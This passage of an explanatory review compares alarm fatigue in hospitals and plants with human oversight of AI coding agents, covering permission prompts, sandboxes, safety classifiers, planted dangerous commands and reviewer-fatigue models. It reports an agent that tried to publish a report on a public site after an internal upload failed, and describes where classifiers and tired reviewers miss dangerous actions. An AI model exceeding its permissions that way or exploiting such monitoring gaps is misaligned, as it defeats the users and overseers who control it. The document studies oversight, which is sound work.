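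A figure of exactly 100% suggests that the software may not have let clinicians override top-tier alerts. If so, it measures the effect of a block rather than doctors' attention. A block prevents careless overrides, but it can also delay a treatment that a doctor has good reason to give. The comparison also involved only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways.

People may override an alert even when it is labeled severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a hospital's software rated very severe between 2019 and 2021, of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides they reviewed were probably reasonable. One combination of two blood thinners produced almost half of the alerts, and the software lacked patient details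 that would have ruled out some of the false ones.

In another study, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than less severe ones. Sorting alerts into severity tiers can help only if the top tier contains few alerts and most of them are correct.

*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity tiers to use or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration uses two, "critical" and "significant", while another proposal has five. The companies that supply the interaction lists rate each drug pair for a typical situation, because they don't know the patient. A hospital that merges alerts from two suppliers may therefore give the same interaction two different ratings.

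### Removing and retuning hospital alarms

A hospital can also turn off some alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the number of medication alerts and the share that clinicians accepted in the five months before and after such a change.

The overall acceptance rate is a poor test of this remedy, because it can rise without any change in behaviour. Suppose doctors accept 30% of 200 severe alerts and 5% of 800 intermediate ones, or 10% of all alerts. If the hospital removes the intermediate alerts, the rate rises to 30%, although the doctors treat severe alerts exactly as before. They also no longer receive the 40 intermediate alerts they used to accept. To show that the change reduced fatigue, the hospital would need to show that acceptance of the severe alerts had risen.

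Staff can also widen a bedside monitor's limits, so that a reading has to be more abnormal to set off an alarm, or add a delay, so that it has to stay abnormal for longer. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates the largest reductions in alarms that these changes could bring.

| Alarm | Change in limit | Fewer alarms with new limit | With 10-second delay | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
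| Low blood oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart rate | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

These are upper bounds, because the records did not show which readings would have kept getting worse. A patient whose heart was still slowing would still set off the alarm, but later. The safety of the new limits is also doubtful. In a survey cited in the same study, anaesthesiologists on average considered 86 mmHg and 48 beats a minute reasonable limits. Even the unit's existing limits were more permissive than these.

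The better hospital projects check for harm as well as counting alarms. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a project that aimed to cut one type of oxygen alarm from 14 to 7 per patient-hour without significantly reducing the time babies spent in the target oxygen range. This is a sensible safeguard, but an average over many hours could hide a case in which one baby's alarm came too late.

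Fewer alarms may also fail to change how staff feel or behave. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings on an intensive care unit's heart monitors and trained the nurses, but concluded that this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

Default settings cannot suit every patient, such as the one in San Francisco whose usual heart rate was near the alarm limit. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tried software that helps nurses choose limits for each patient, and collected data for two months before and after its introduction in a 56-bed unit. They note that nurses may not customise alarms because of competing demands and alarm fatigue itself, so nurses who most need quieter monitors may not have time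 to adjust them.

*Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* reports fewer adverse outcomes linked to alarm handling in anaesthesia after a programme of changes. Those linked to monitor threshold settings fell from 25 to 14, and those linked to awareness of monitor alarms fell from 23 to 11. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the department. Staff who know about a programme may also work more carefully for a while, or classify problems differently.

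### Limits on the number of alarms

Industrial plants have tried to cap the number of alarms an operator receives. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator. ISA-18.2 sets the manageable maximum at about two every ten minutes. These figures come from industry experience and judgment, not from experiments that counted missed hazards at different alarm rates.

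The lower figure allows six alarms an hour. If each takes three minutes to check, as in the example of the security analyst, alarms take 18 minutes of every hour. Twelve an hour would take 36. A limit that suits three-minute checks could be far too high for alarms that take ten minutes each. Plants also need a separate limit for bursts, because days of quiet can make the average look acceptable even when an alarm flood follows.

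The limit applies to the operator, not to each monitor. Two monitors that each raise one alarm every ten minutes together reach the maximum manageable rate under ISA-18.2, even though each seems acceptable alone. A manager who adds a third has to remove alarms elsewhere. This discipline is useful, but the easiest way to meet the limit is to raise thresholds, which lowers the hit rate. A plant that reports only its alarm rate could therefore appear to improve while detecting fewer hazards.

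### Planted test cases

Real hazards are often so rare that an organisation can't tell whether people still respond to them. It can find out by planting realistic test cases. For example, airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, then notify the screener that it was a test.

Different tests measure different parts of the formula from the first section. Fake alerts measure R, the chance that the person responds properly. Fake hazards that the monitors are set to ignore measure U, the chance that the person notices a hazard unaided. Fake hazards that pass through the whole system test the monitors and the person together.

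Useful results take many tests. If staff catch all 30 planted cases, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. It takes about 200 cases before a change and 200 after it to reliably detect a fall in the response rate from 90% to 80%. A small team might need months to collect that many cases, and other things could change in the meantime.

Planted cases may also keep people responding, because they raise the share of alerts that deserve a response. Suppose a monitor, like the single collision sensor, raises 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. Adding 90 realistic planted cases increases that share from 15.4% to 26.7%. Someone who matches their response rate to the share would answer 24 of the 90 real hazards instead of 14, but also 132 false alerts instead of 76. For someone who already lacks time, the extra alerts could do more harm than good.

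The tests have to be hard to recognise, or people will respond only to them. There also has to be a quick way to call off the response, since an analyst who believes a planted attack is real might shut down a working server. Worse, someone who has seen many tests may mistake a real attack for a test.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | How it can lead to missed hazards | Strength of evidence |
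|---|---|---|---|
| Merged display | Having to watch several places | Sources become harder to tell apart | Weak: small driving experiments |
| Ranking by urgency | Lack of time | Low-ranked hazards may never get a check | Weak: mostly reasoning and incident reports |
| Suppressing follow-on alerts | Alarm floods | A second fault stays hidden | Weak: reasoning from accidents |
| Graded alerts | Late warnings | Mild alerts may cause habituation over time | Weak to moderate: one simulator experiment on performance, with no significant difference in crashes |
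| Likelihood alarms | Distrust caused by false alerts | People ignore the less certain warnings | Mixed: benefits in some laboratory tasks, none in others |
| Stricter threshold | Distrust caused by false alerts | The monitor itself misses more | Moderate in one laboratory task, untested for rare and serious hazards |
| Severity tiers | Too many minor alerts | Doctors may neglect the lower tiers | Mixed: high acceptance at one hospital, very high override rates at another |
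| Removing or retuning alarms | Nuisance alerts and lack of time | Some alarms come late or never | Weak for staff responses and patient outcomes |
| Alarm-rate limits | Lack of time | Plants may raise thresholds to meet them | Weak: industry judgment |
| Planted test cases | Not knowing whether people still respond | People may take a real hazard for a test | Sound as a measurement, uncertain as a remedy |

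## People who receive flags and approval requests from AI systems

Developers of AI coding agents have tried several of these remedies on their own products, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published results. A coding agent is a program in which a language model plans a programming task and carries it out by editing files and running commands. It can do damage, for instance by deleting the wrong data, so many agents ask the user to allow or refuse an action before they take it. Other software may check the same action and raise a flag, an alert about something an agent has done or is about to do.

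### How a flag reaches a person

After an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the user got a prompt to choose what to do next. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists this among three incidents that the company's automatic checks prevented.

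Few actions reach a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, screens them. Fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The classifier makes a quick decision. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, reasoning in writing before it makes a final decision.

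When the software blocks an action, it sends the agent an instruction to find a safer way. The agent often finds one, or it may ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to the user.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. When Codex needs to go beyond those limits, OpenAI can send the request to a second agent instead of the user. If the second agent refuses, Codex must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask. When a person decides, they can approve the action once or allow that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

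| Step | Effect on the person's queue |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules and sandbox | Remove requests before anyone reviews them |
| Two-stage classifier | Merges two verdicts into one |
| Block returned to the agent | Holds a flag back unless blocks pile up |
| Approval for a whole session | Merges later requests of the same type into one decision |
| Separate monitor of the agent's reasoning | Adds flags, unless another step merges them |
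| More agents working at once | Adds requests and flags from each agent |

Anthropic's classifier does not receive the agent's written reasoning, because a persuasive excuse might sway the verdict. A separate monitor can read that reasoning. Anthropic considers the two complementary, since the classifier can catch a harmful action whose reasoning gives nothing away, and the monitor can catch bad intentions behind a harmless-looking action. Their errors probably overlap less than those of two monitors reading the same text. But if both alert the same person directly, that person has two sets of flags to handle. Additional agents add to the load. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene among the possible failures of such systems.

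Some warnings go to the AI agent instead of a person. Claude Code scans web pages and files for hidden instructions that could hijack the agent, and adds a warning to the text the agent reads. This saves the user an alert, but protection then depends on how the agent responds.

Other flags arrive after the action. A safety pipeline at Anthropic flags sessions for review, and in one analysis a model rated each flagged session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A reviewer could use such ratings to review the worst cases first.

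### How many requests automatic checks remove

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Automatic review can remove most of the rest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents at OpenAI.

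| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Crossed the boundary with the reviewing agent's approval | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests, which would take two hours at ten seconds each. The user could spend five minutes on each of the three remaining requests and finish in 15 minutes. The share of requests that remain depends on the task and on how strict the sandbox is, so other users could get many more.

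The user no longer sees the 713 actions that the reviewing agent approved, so any dangerous ones among them go ahead. The reviewing agent also never receives actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped the user's wishes, and it refused 90.3% of them. They warn that testers misled it and that it does not guarantee security.

Merging signals can reduce false alarms but let more dangerous actions through, as happened with Anthropic's two-stage classifier. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, or about 850. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, or about 40. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

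An action is blocked only if both stages flag it, which is the "both" rule from the collision-sensor example. The second stage uses the same model and input as the first with a different final instruction, so it is not an independent check, and the two stages probably share many mistakes.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could help most in these cases because they know what they meant and the classifier has to infer it, but automatic approval lets the action proceed without asking them.

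Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would overwhelm a reviewer if dangerous actions were rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 83% of those. In a million actions, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only 2% of its blocks would be correct. Sending every block to a person would recreate the conditions for a cry-wolf effect. If blocks go back to the agent first, it usually has to retry only once after a false alarm.

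Anthropic also reports that at the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. That gives some idea of how often the classifier intervenes, but not how often it interrupts a person. The posts on automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex don't report how long people spend on each request, which would help show whether their attention fades.

### What a high approval rate can mean

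Anthropic reported in an August 2026 post that Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts; the figure in its earlier post was 93%. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex, which developers call approval fatigue. In another engineering post, it claims that users pay less attention to each request as the number of approvals grows, but it gives no measurements there.

Like the override rate in hospitals, the approval rate doesn't separate correct decisions from mistakes. Most requests are probably harmless, and approving those is correct. Suppose ten requests in 10,000 are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all ten, along with 290 harmless ones they didn't want. A careless user might refuse one dangerous request and 299 harmless ones. Both users would approve 97% of requests, although the careless one would approve nine dangerous ones.

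Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. However, users may reject a safe plan because they disagree about how to do the job. The rejection rate shows that users read plans, but not what they would do with a dangerous command.

A better test is whether the approval rate changes with the content of the requests. Suppose a user refuses 7 requests in 100, and a sandbox then removes 84 harmless ones that they would have approved. If the user is paying attention, they will still refuse 7 of the remaining 16, and their approval rate will fall to 56%. If it stays at 93%, either the user isn't telling requests apart or the sandbox has also removed requests they would have refused.

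*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, proposes other signs that reviewers are paying less attention. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent's actions become more complex. Reviewers may also stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign is ambiguous by itself, since a reviewer may get faster through practice. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer who knows they are being timed could wait before clicking.

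Many users avoid the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Almost half of users of the command-line version have written their own rules to allow certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any script in a general programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users. Some of these people may have good reasons, such as working on a machine that holds nothing valuable, but they have no chance to stop a dangerous action if no request appears.

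The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises gradually as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the Anthropic study.

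Experienced users may therefore be intervening occasionally instead of checking every action. But some of the rise in interruptions could occur because people who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. The study also compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it early, which would leave fewer of them in the experienced group.

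### Dangerous commands planted among harmless ones

Anthropic used planted test cases to measure whether people catch dangerous commands, which an approval rate can't show. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran its classifier on the same commands.

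| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but Anthropic makes and sells the product, so an independent replication would be useful.

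The table also gives a rare measurement of two detectors on the same events. If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. With a person reading every prompt, the system would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. If both had to object, as when a classifier only advises and the person makes the final decision, they would have stopped only 137, or 13%. That figure is probably too low for a real system like this, because a warning from the classifier would make people look harder.

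Testers were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught 6. The commands it missed probably looked harmless to people too. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few unusual ones could account for much of this pattern.

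Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is close to Ray and colleagues' proposed definition of fatigue, a fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. The cause is unclear, since testers may have habituated to the prompts, grown tired, or learned that the prompts were always harmless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click through prompts quickly may see more of them in a session, so the late group may have been less careful from the start.

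Fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. If every tester had kept stopping commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and 874 of the 910 misses would still have happened. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, perhaps because they didn't understand it, trusted the agent, or had learned to click through such prompts before the study began.

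They also had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, which may have made them approve too readily. People working on their own projects might do better. The comparison also doesn't report the classifier's false alarms in the same sessions, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low false-alarm rate on Anthropic's internal traffic suggests that the classifier wasn't blocking everything, but that rate comes from a different set of actions.

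Anthropic's figures from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to either mode and a model graded the harm.

### How developers say they review an agent's work

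People who oversee agents do more than answer prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers let the developers explain what oversight meant to them, then grouped their answers by theme.

The developers said they supervised the agent by setting limits before a task, planning the work with it, sometimes watching it run, and reviewing the result. Planning took real effort. Several split large jobs so that each piece changed little code and they could test it separately.

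Few users watched the agent as it worked. Most never deliberately read its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. Instead, they noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. Users could miss more when an agent works for hours.

For reviewing the result, the developers had four shortcuts.

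| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Judge the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests miss the fault |
| Skim the code or a summary for anything odd | The fault looks ordinary |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar material | The agent is wrong and the user can't tell |

Tests can work like a second monitor, but the agent sometimes writes them as well as the code. If it has misunderstood the task, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake, and a passing test is then weak evidence that the code does what the user wanted. One developer gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched. As with the unanimous advisers that Tsuchiya and Baba tested, this confidence is misplaced if the agents tend to make the same errors.

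Developers may take these shortcuts for reasons other than fatigue. Reading all of an agent's code can take so long that it cancels the benefit of using one, and a developer may have to read it again after every correction. The researchers disagreed at first about whether the shortcuts were dangerous or simply a way of coping, but settled on calling them imperfect but necessary. Some developers also checked code more carefully when more was at stake. One let an agent "run wild" on demonstrations, while another approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on.

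The study is good evidence that these habits exist, but it can't show how common they are or how many faults they let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. All were regular users, and their tools are now more than a year old.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities people need to oversee it. Developers can't test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to supervise it as it runs. That person must follow plans, actions and reasoning that appear faster than anyone can read them, often while using the agent for their own work. They also get less practice at the task itself, so they become less able to judge how well the agent does it.

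The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward confident summaries over work that deserves approval.

The least supported claim is that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, accounts by individual users, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows that a programmer becomes worse at spotting a dangerous command after months of approving an agent's actions. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, and a night's sleep might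 reverse it, as it partly did for people who kept seeing the same security warnings. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential danger but don't measure it.

They also answer three objections. People might adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. Better explanations might help, but users have to read them with attention that is already running short. The hope that better-trained models will need no oversight depends on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

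A more persuasive reply is that people review hundreds of small requests badly, but could review a few important ones much better. Users reject 39% of plans, and experienced developers put much of their effort into planning. A person could judge the goal and the method, which they understand, and leave individual commands to a classifier, which caught far more of the dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend automatic checks and reviewing related actions in batches, but argue that organisations also need to give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, and have them practise regularly without AI.

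The reply depends on agents following the plans people approve. A user can read a plan carefully and still not know about a command the agent adds later. It would also help to know whether people catch dangerous steps in a plan as reliably as steps they dislike. Someone could test this by planting dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among prompts.

### What the law asks of an overseer

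The EU AI Act makes human oversight one of the main safeguards for high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act requires overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and intervene. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite Article 14 as the source of the duty to understand a system's limits and detect anomalies.

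Every tester in Anthropic's study could refuse the dangerous command, but only about one in seven did. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically do what they require at each decision. A record of who approved what would show only that somebody clicked, so an organisation that wanted to show that its oversight worked could report how many planted hazards its reviewers catch.

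### How this differs from driving and hospitals

| | Driver | Hospital staff | Person approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to respond** | A few seconds at most | Often minutes | As long as they like, because the agent waits |
| **Frequency of the hazard** | Very rare | Rare compared with the number of alarms | Probably very rare |
| **Errors that monitors share** | Sensors can fail in the same weather | Several alarms can come from one harmless cause | Agent and reviewer may be similar models |
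| **Checking the evidence** | Look at the road | Examine the patient | Read the command and work out its effects |

An approval request pauses a risky action until the person answers. A second screen slowed drivers by 0.3 seconds, but that delay would make no difference here, so accuracy matters much more than speed. However, the user's own work also has to wait, and approving is the quickest way to resume it. As with a drug alert, a habitual click lets the action go ahead. When a monitor raises a flag while the agent keeps working, the action no longer waits for an answer, and a person with many agents could face something closer to an alarm flood.

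Users can read a command before they approve it, which should limit any cry-wolf effect, but reading a command is harder than looking at the road because the command's effects may depend on files and servers the user has never seen. One of the developers interviewed had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Unlike air traffic controllers, who follow the traffic with or without alerts, most of these developers didn't follow what the agent was doing. The agent's explanations are a poor substitute for following its work. One developer said they were wrong about 10% of the time and always sounded confident.

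In software, a second monitor can also send its alerts to the agent instead of the person, an option that drivers and nurses seldom have. If either of two classifiers can block an action, there will be more false blocks, but the agent handles most of them, so they take little of the person's attention. The break-even calculation for the second collision sensor applies again if the second monitor sends its own requests to the person.

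In that case, the margin may be very small. It was only 9.1% for the two independent sensors, whereas the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused was about 70% lower after 50 prompts than early in a session. A monitor that doubled the number of prompts would bring users to 50 in half the time. This comparison assumes that the prompts caused the decline, which the study can't establish. None of the studies described here gave the same overseer one monitor and then several. Anthropic's method could do so with a small change, by adding a second monitor's prompts to half of the sessions and planting the same dangerous commands in all of them.

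## Models of a reviewer whose attention runs out

The break-even calculation treated R, the chance of a proper response, as a number that a second monitor might lower by some unknown amount. Several recent models instead treat R as a curve that falls as the person reviews more cases. These models can show how an overseer would respond if their attention ran down in that way.

### From a fixed reviewer to a tiring one

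Researchers call the problem of choosing which cases to pass to a person "learning to defer". In the standard version, software estimates how likely it and the person each are to be right, and passes the case on if the person is at least as likely to be right. Suppose the software is 80% sure about a scan and a radiologist gets 90% of such scans right. Under this rule, the radiologist gets the scan, whether it is the first of the day or the two-hundredth.

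If the radiologist tires, the software should compare its accuracy with their current accuracy, which may have dropped below 80% by the afternoon. It should also account for later scans, because each scan it sends leaves the radiologist a little less accurate for the rest of the day. It may therefore be better not to send a scan on which they are only slightly more accurate than the software.

Too many cases can cause problems besides tiredness. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit that the overloaded security analyst ran into as a formula, in which the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review takes cannot exceed the reviewer's time. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer checks a draft only if the risk of an error seems high enough, and raises that threshold when other work is waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models congestion as a delay,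 so reviews arrive late instead of getting worse.

### Limits on workload and fatigue curves

The simplest way to protect a reviewer is to cap their workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called DeCCaF. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case, then looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps everyone within their limit. In this model, a reviewer's accuracy depends on the case but not on how many they have already done, so nearing the limit doesn't make them less accurate.

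Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications that another model had flagged as possible fraud, using teams of nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% and clearly beat its main rival in five of six scenarios. But the test assigned about a tenth of the alerts to each analyst and to the software, so it measured the benefit of matching cases to analysts and provides little evidence about how many cases to send to people.

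*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy changes with workload. In its system, FALCON, the simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Only the cases the person receives add to their workload, which resets to zero at the start of each session. FALCON trains on many such sessions and learns when to save the person for later cases, within a limit on how many it may send.

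Zhang and colleagues scored each system by its average accuracy across all budgets, from sending every case to the person to sending none. The scores below, out of 100, are for one set of images and systems trained for the particular fatigue pattern.

| Assumed fatigue | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The advantage grew with the assumed fatigue. The increase was less regular when the systems had not trained for the particular fatigue pattern, at 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points. Dividing the cases between person and software beat leaving them all to either one when fatigue was normal or rapid, but not when the person hardly tired.

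These results show that a system can exploit a fatigue curve if people follow one, but all the people were simulated. In the most realistic test, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They still generated the individual answers at random and assumed that an easy case is as tiring as a hard one.

### A simulated person approving an agent's actions

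Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies these ideas to a coding agent, and credits the tiring reviewer to FALCON and the workload limits to DeCCaF. A program called a guard gives each of the agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Write l for the number of reviews so far and C for the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. Their reliability, or chance of stopping a dangerous action, is:

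r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

The modeled reviewer stops every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. Each further review lowers the share they stop by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, they stop 50% of dangerous actions after 50 reviews and 20% after 65.

Turan ran this on 125 actions, 83 of them labelled dangerous. Either the guard or the tired reviewer could let a dangerous action through.

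| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, the system was safer when the person saw fewer actions. Turan also warns that an attacker could exploit an overloaded reviewer.

### Why sending everything does worse

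Suppose the guard sends one extra action near the start of a long session to a person with a capacity of 25. Every later action moves back one place in the queue, so the person's reliability drops by two percentage points on each of the 40 actions on the declining part of the curve. If a share d of those 40 are dangerous, the person will stop 0.8 × d fewer of them on average (40 × 0.02 × d). The person reviews the extra action perfectly, and it has a chance p of being dangerous, so sending it reduces the danger only if p is greater than 0.8 × d. The guard should therefore let an early action go ahead if it is clearly less risky than the ones the person will see when tired.

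This loss occurs only because the extra action comes before the others. If the person could review the riskiest actions first, a low-risk action would come last and delay nothing. Even a reviewer whose attention was at its floor would have a 20% chance of stopping it if it was dangerous. In Turan's model, sending every action in order of risk would therefore never let through more dangerous actions than sending only some of them. Requests usually can't be reordered when an agent waits for each approval, but someone who reviews finished sessions could start with the riskiest actions.

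The order also affects Turan's figures. Sending everything at a capacity of 25 let through 57% of the dangerous actions. If those actions had been evenly spread through the list, about 51% would have got through, so they probably came later than average.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Turan acknowledges that a best share below 100% follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about people. Its exact value also depends heavily on the mix of actions. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, so even a perfect guard that sent only the dangerous ones would have sent 66%. At a capacity of 25, the tired person would still have let 37% of the dangerous ones through. In ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, a good guard would send a much smaller share.

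The reference labels for dangerous actions are also debatable. Turan alone wrote them, and 52 of the 83 dangerous actions only needed approval, such as discarding work the user had not backed up. A person who approves one of these may be right, but the simulation can count the approval as a failure.

To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time. No people took part, so human reviewers might disagree more or less than this.

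The assumed rate of decline matters most, and the best measurements of people making many similar decisions in a row suggest a much slower decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings of breast scans in Norway in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*. Radiologists' estimated hit rate was 88.6% at the tenth scan since a break, 86.9% at the hundredth and 82.4% at the three-hundredth. They lost about 0.02 percentage points per scan, a hundredth of the rate in Turan's formula.

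With the Norwegian rate of decline and a capacity of 25, a person who reviewed all 125 of Turan's actions would miss at most about one dangerous action. Sending the reviewer fewer actions would then help only if the guard could hold back harmless ones without also allowing dangerous ones. Turan's guard could avoid allowing any dangerous action only by sending almost all the harmless ones too, so the best policy would be to send nearly everything.

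Some experts' performance may not decline over a long run of cases. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read scans from more than a million women in England. Their cancer detection did not fall over 200 consecutive cases. They also got faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the two-hundredth case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

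However, these experts chose their own pace and breaks, and knew that a miss could lead to a death. The drop among Anthropic's testers suggests that people who approve an agent's commands may tire much sooner. Those testers also missed most dangerous commands early in a session, so the formula's assumption of a perfect fresh reviewer is far too optimistic for people like them.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers can catch more when they review only some of the cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which sending only selected cases for review raised the hit rate by about 15% over reviewing everything, at the same low false-alarm rate. But this was a single comparison at one threshold, and it doesn't show how the reviewer's reliability changes from one review to the next.

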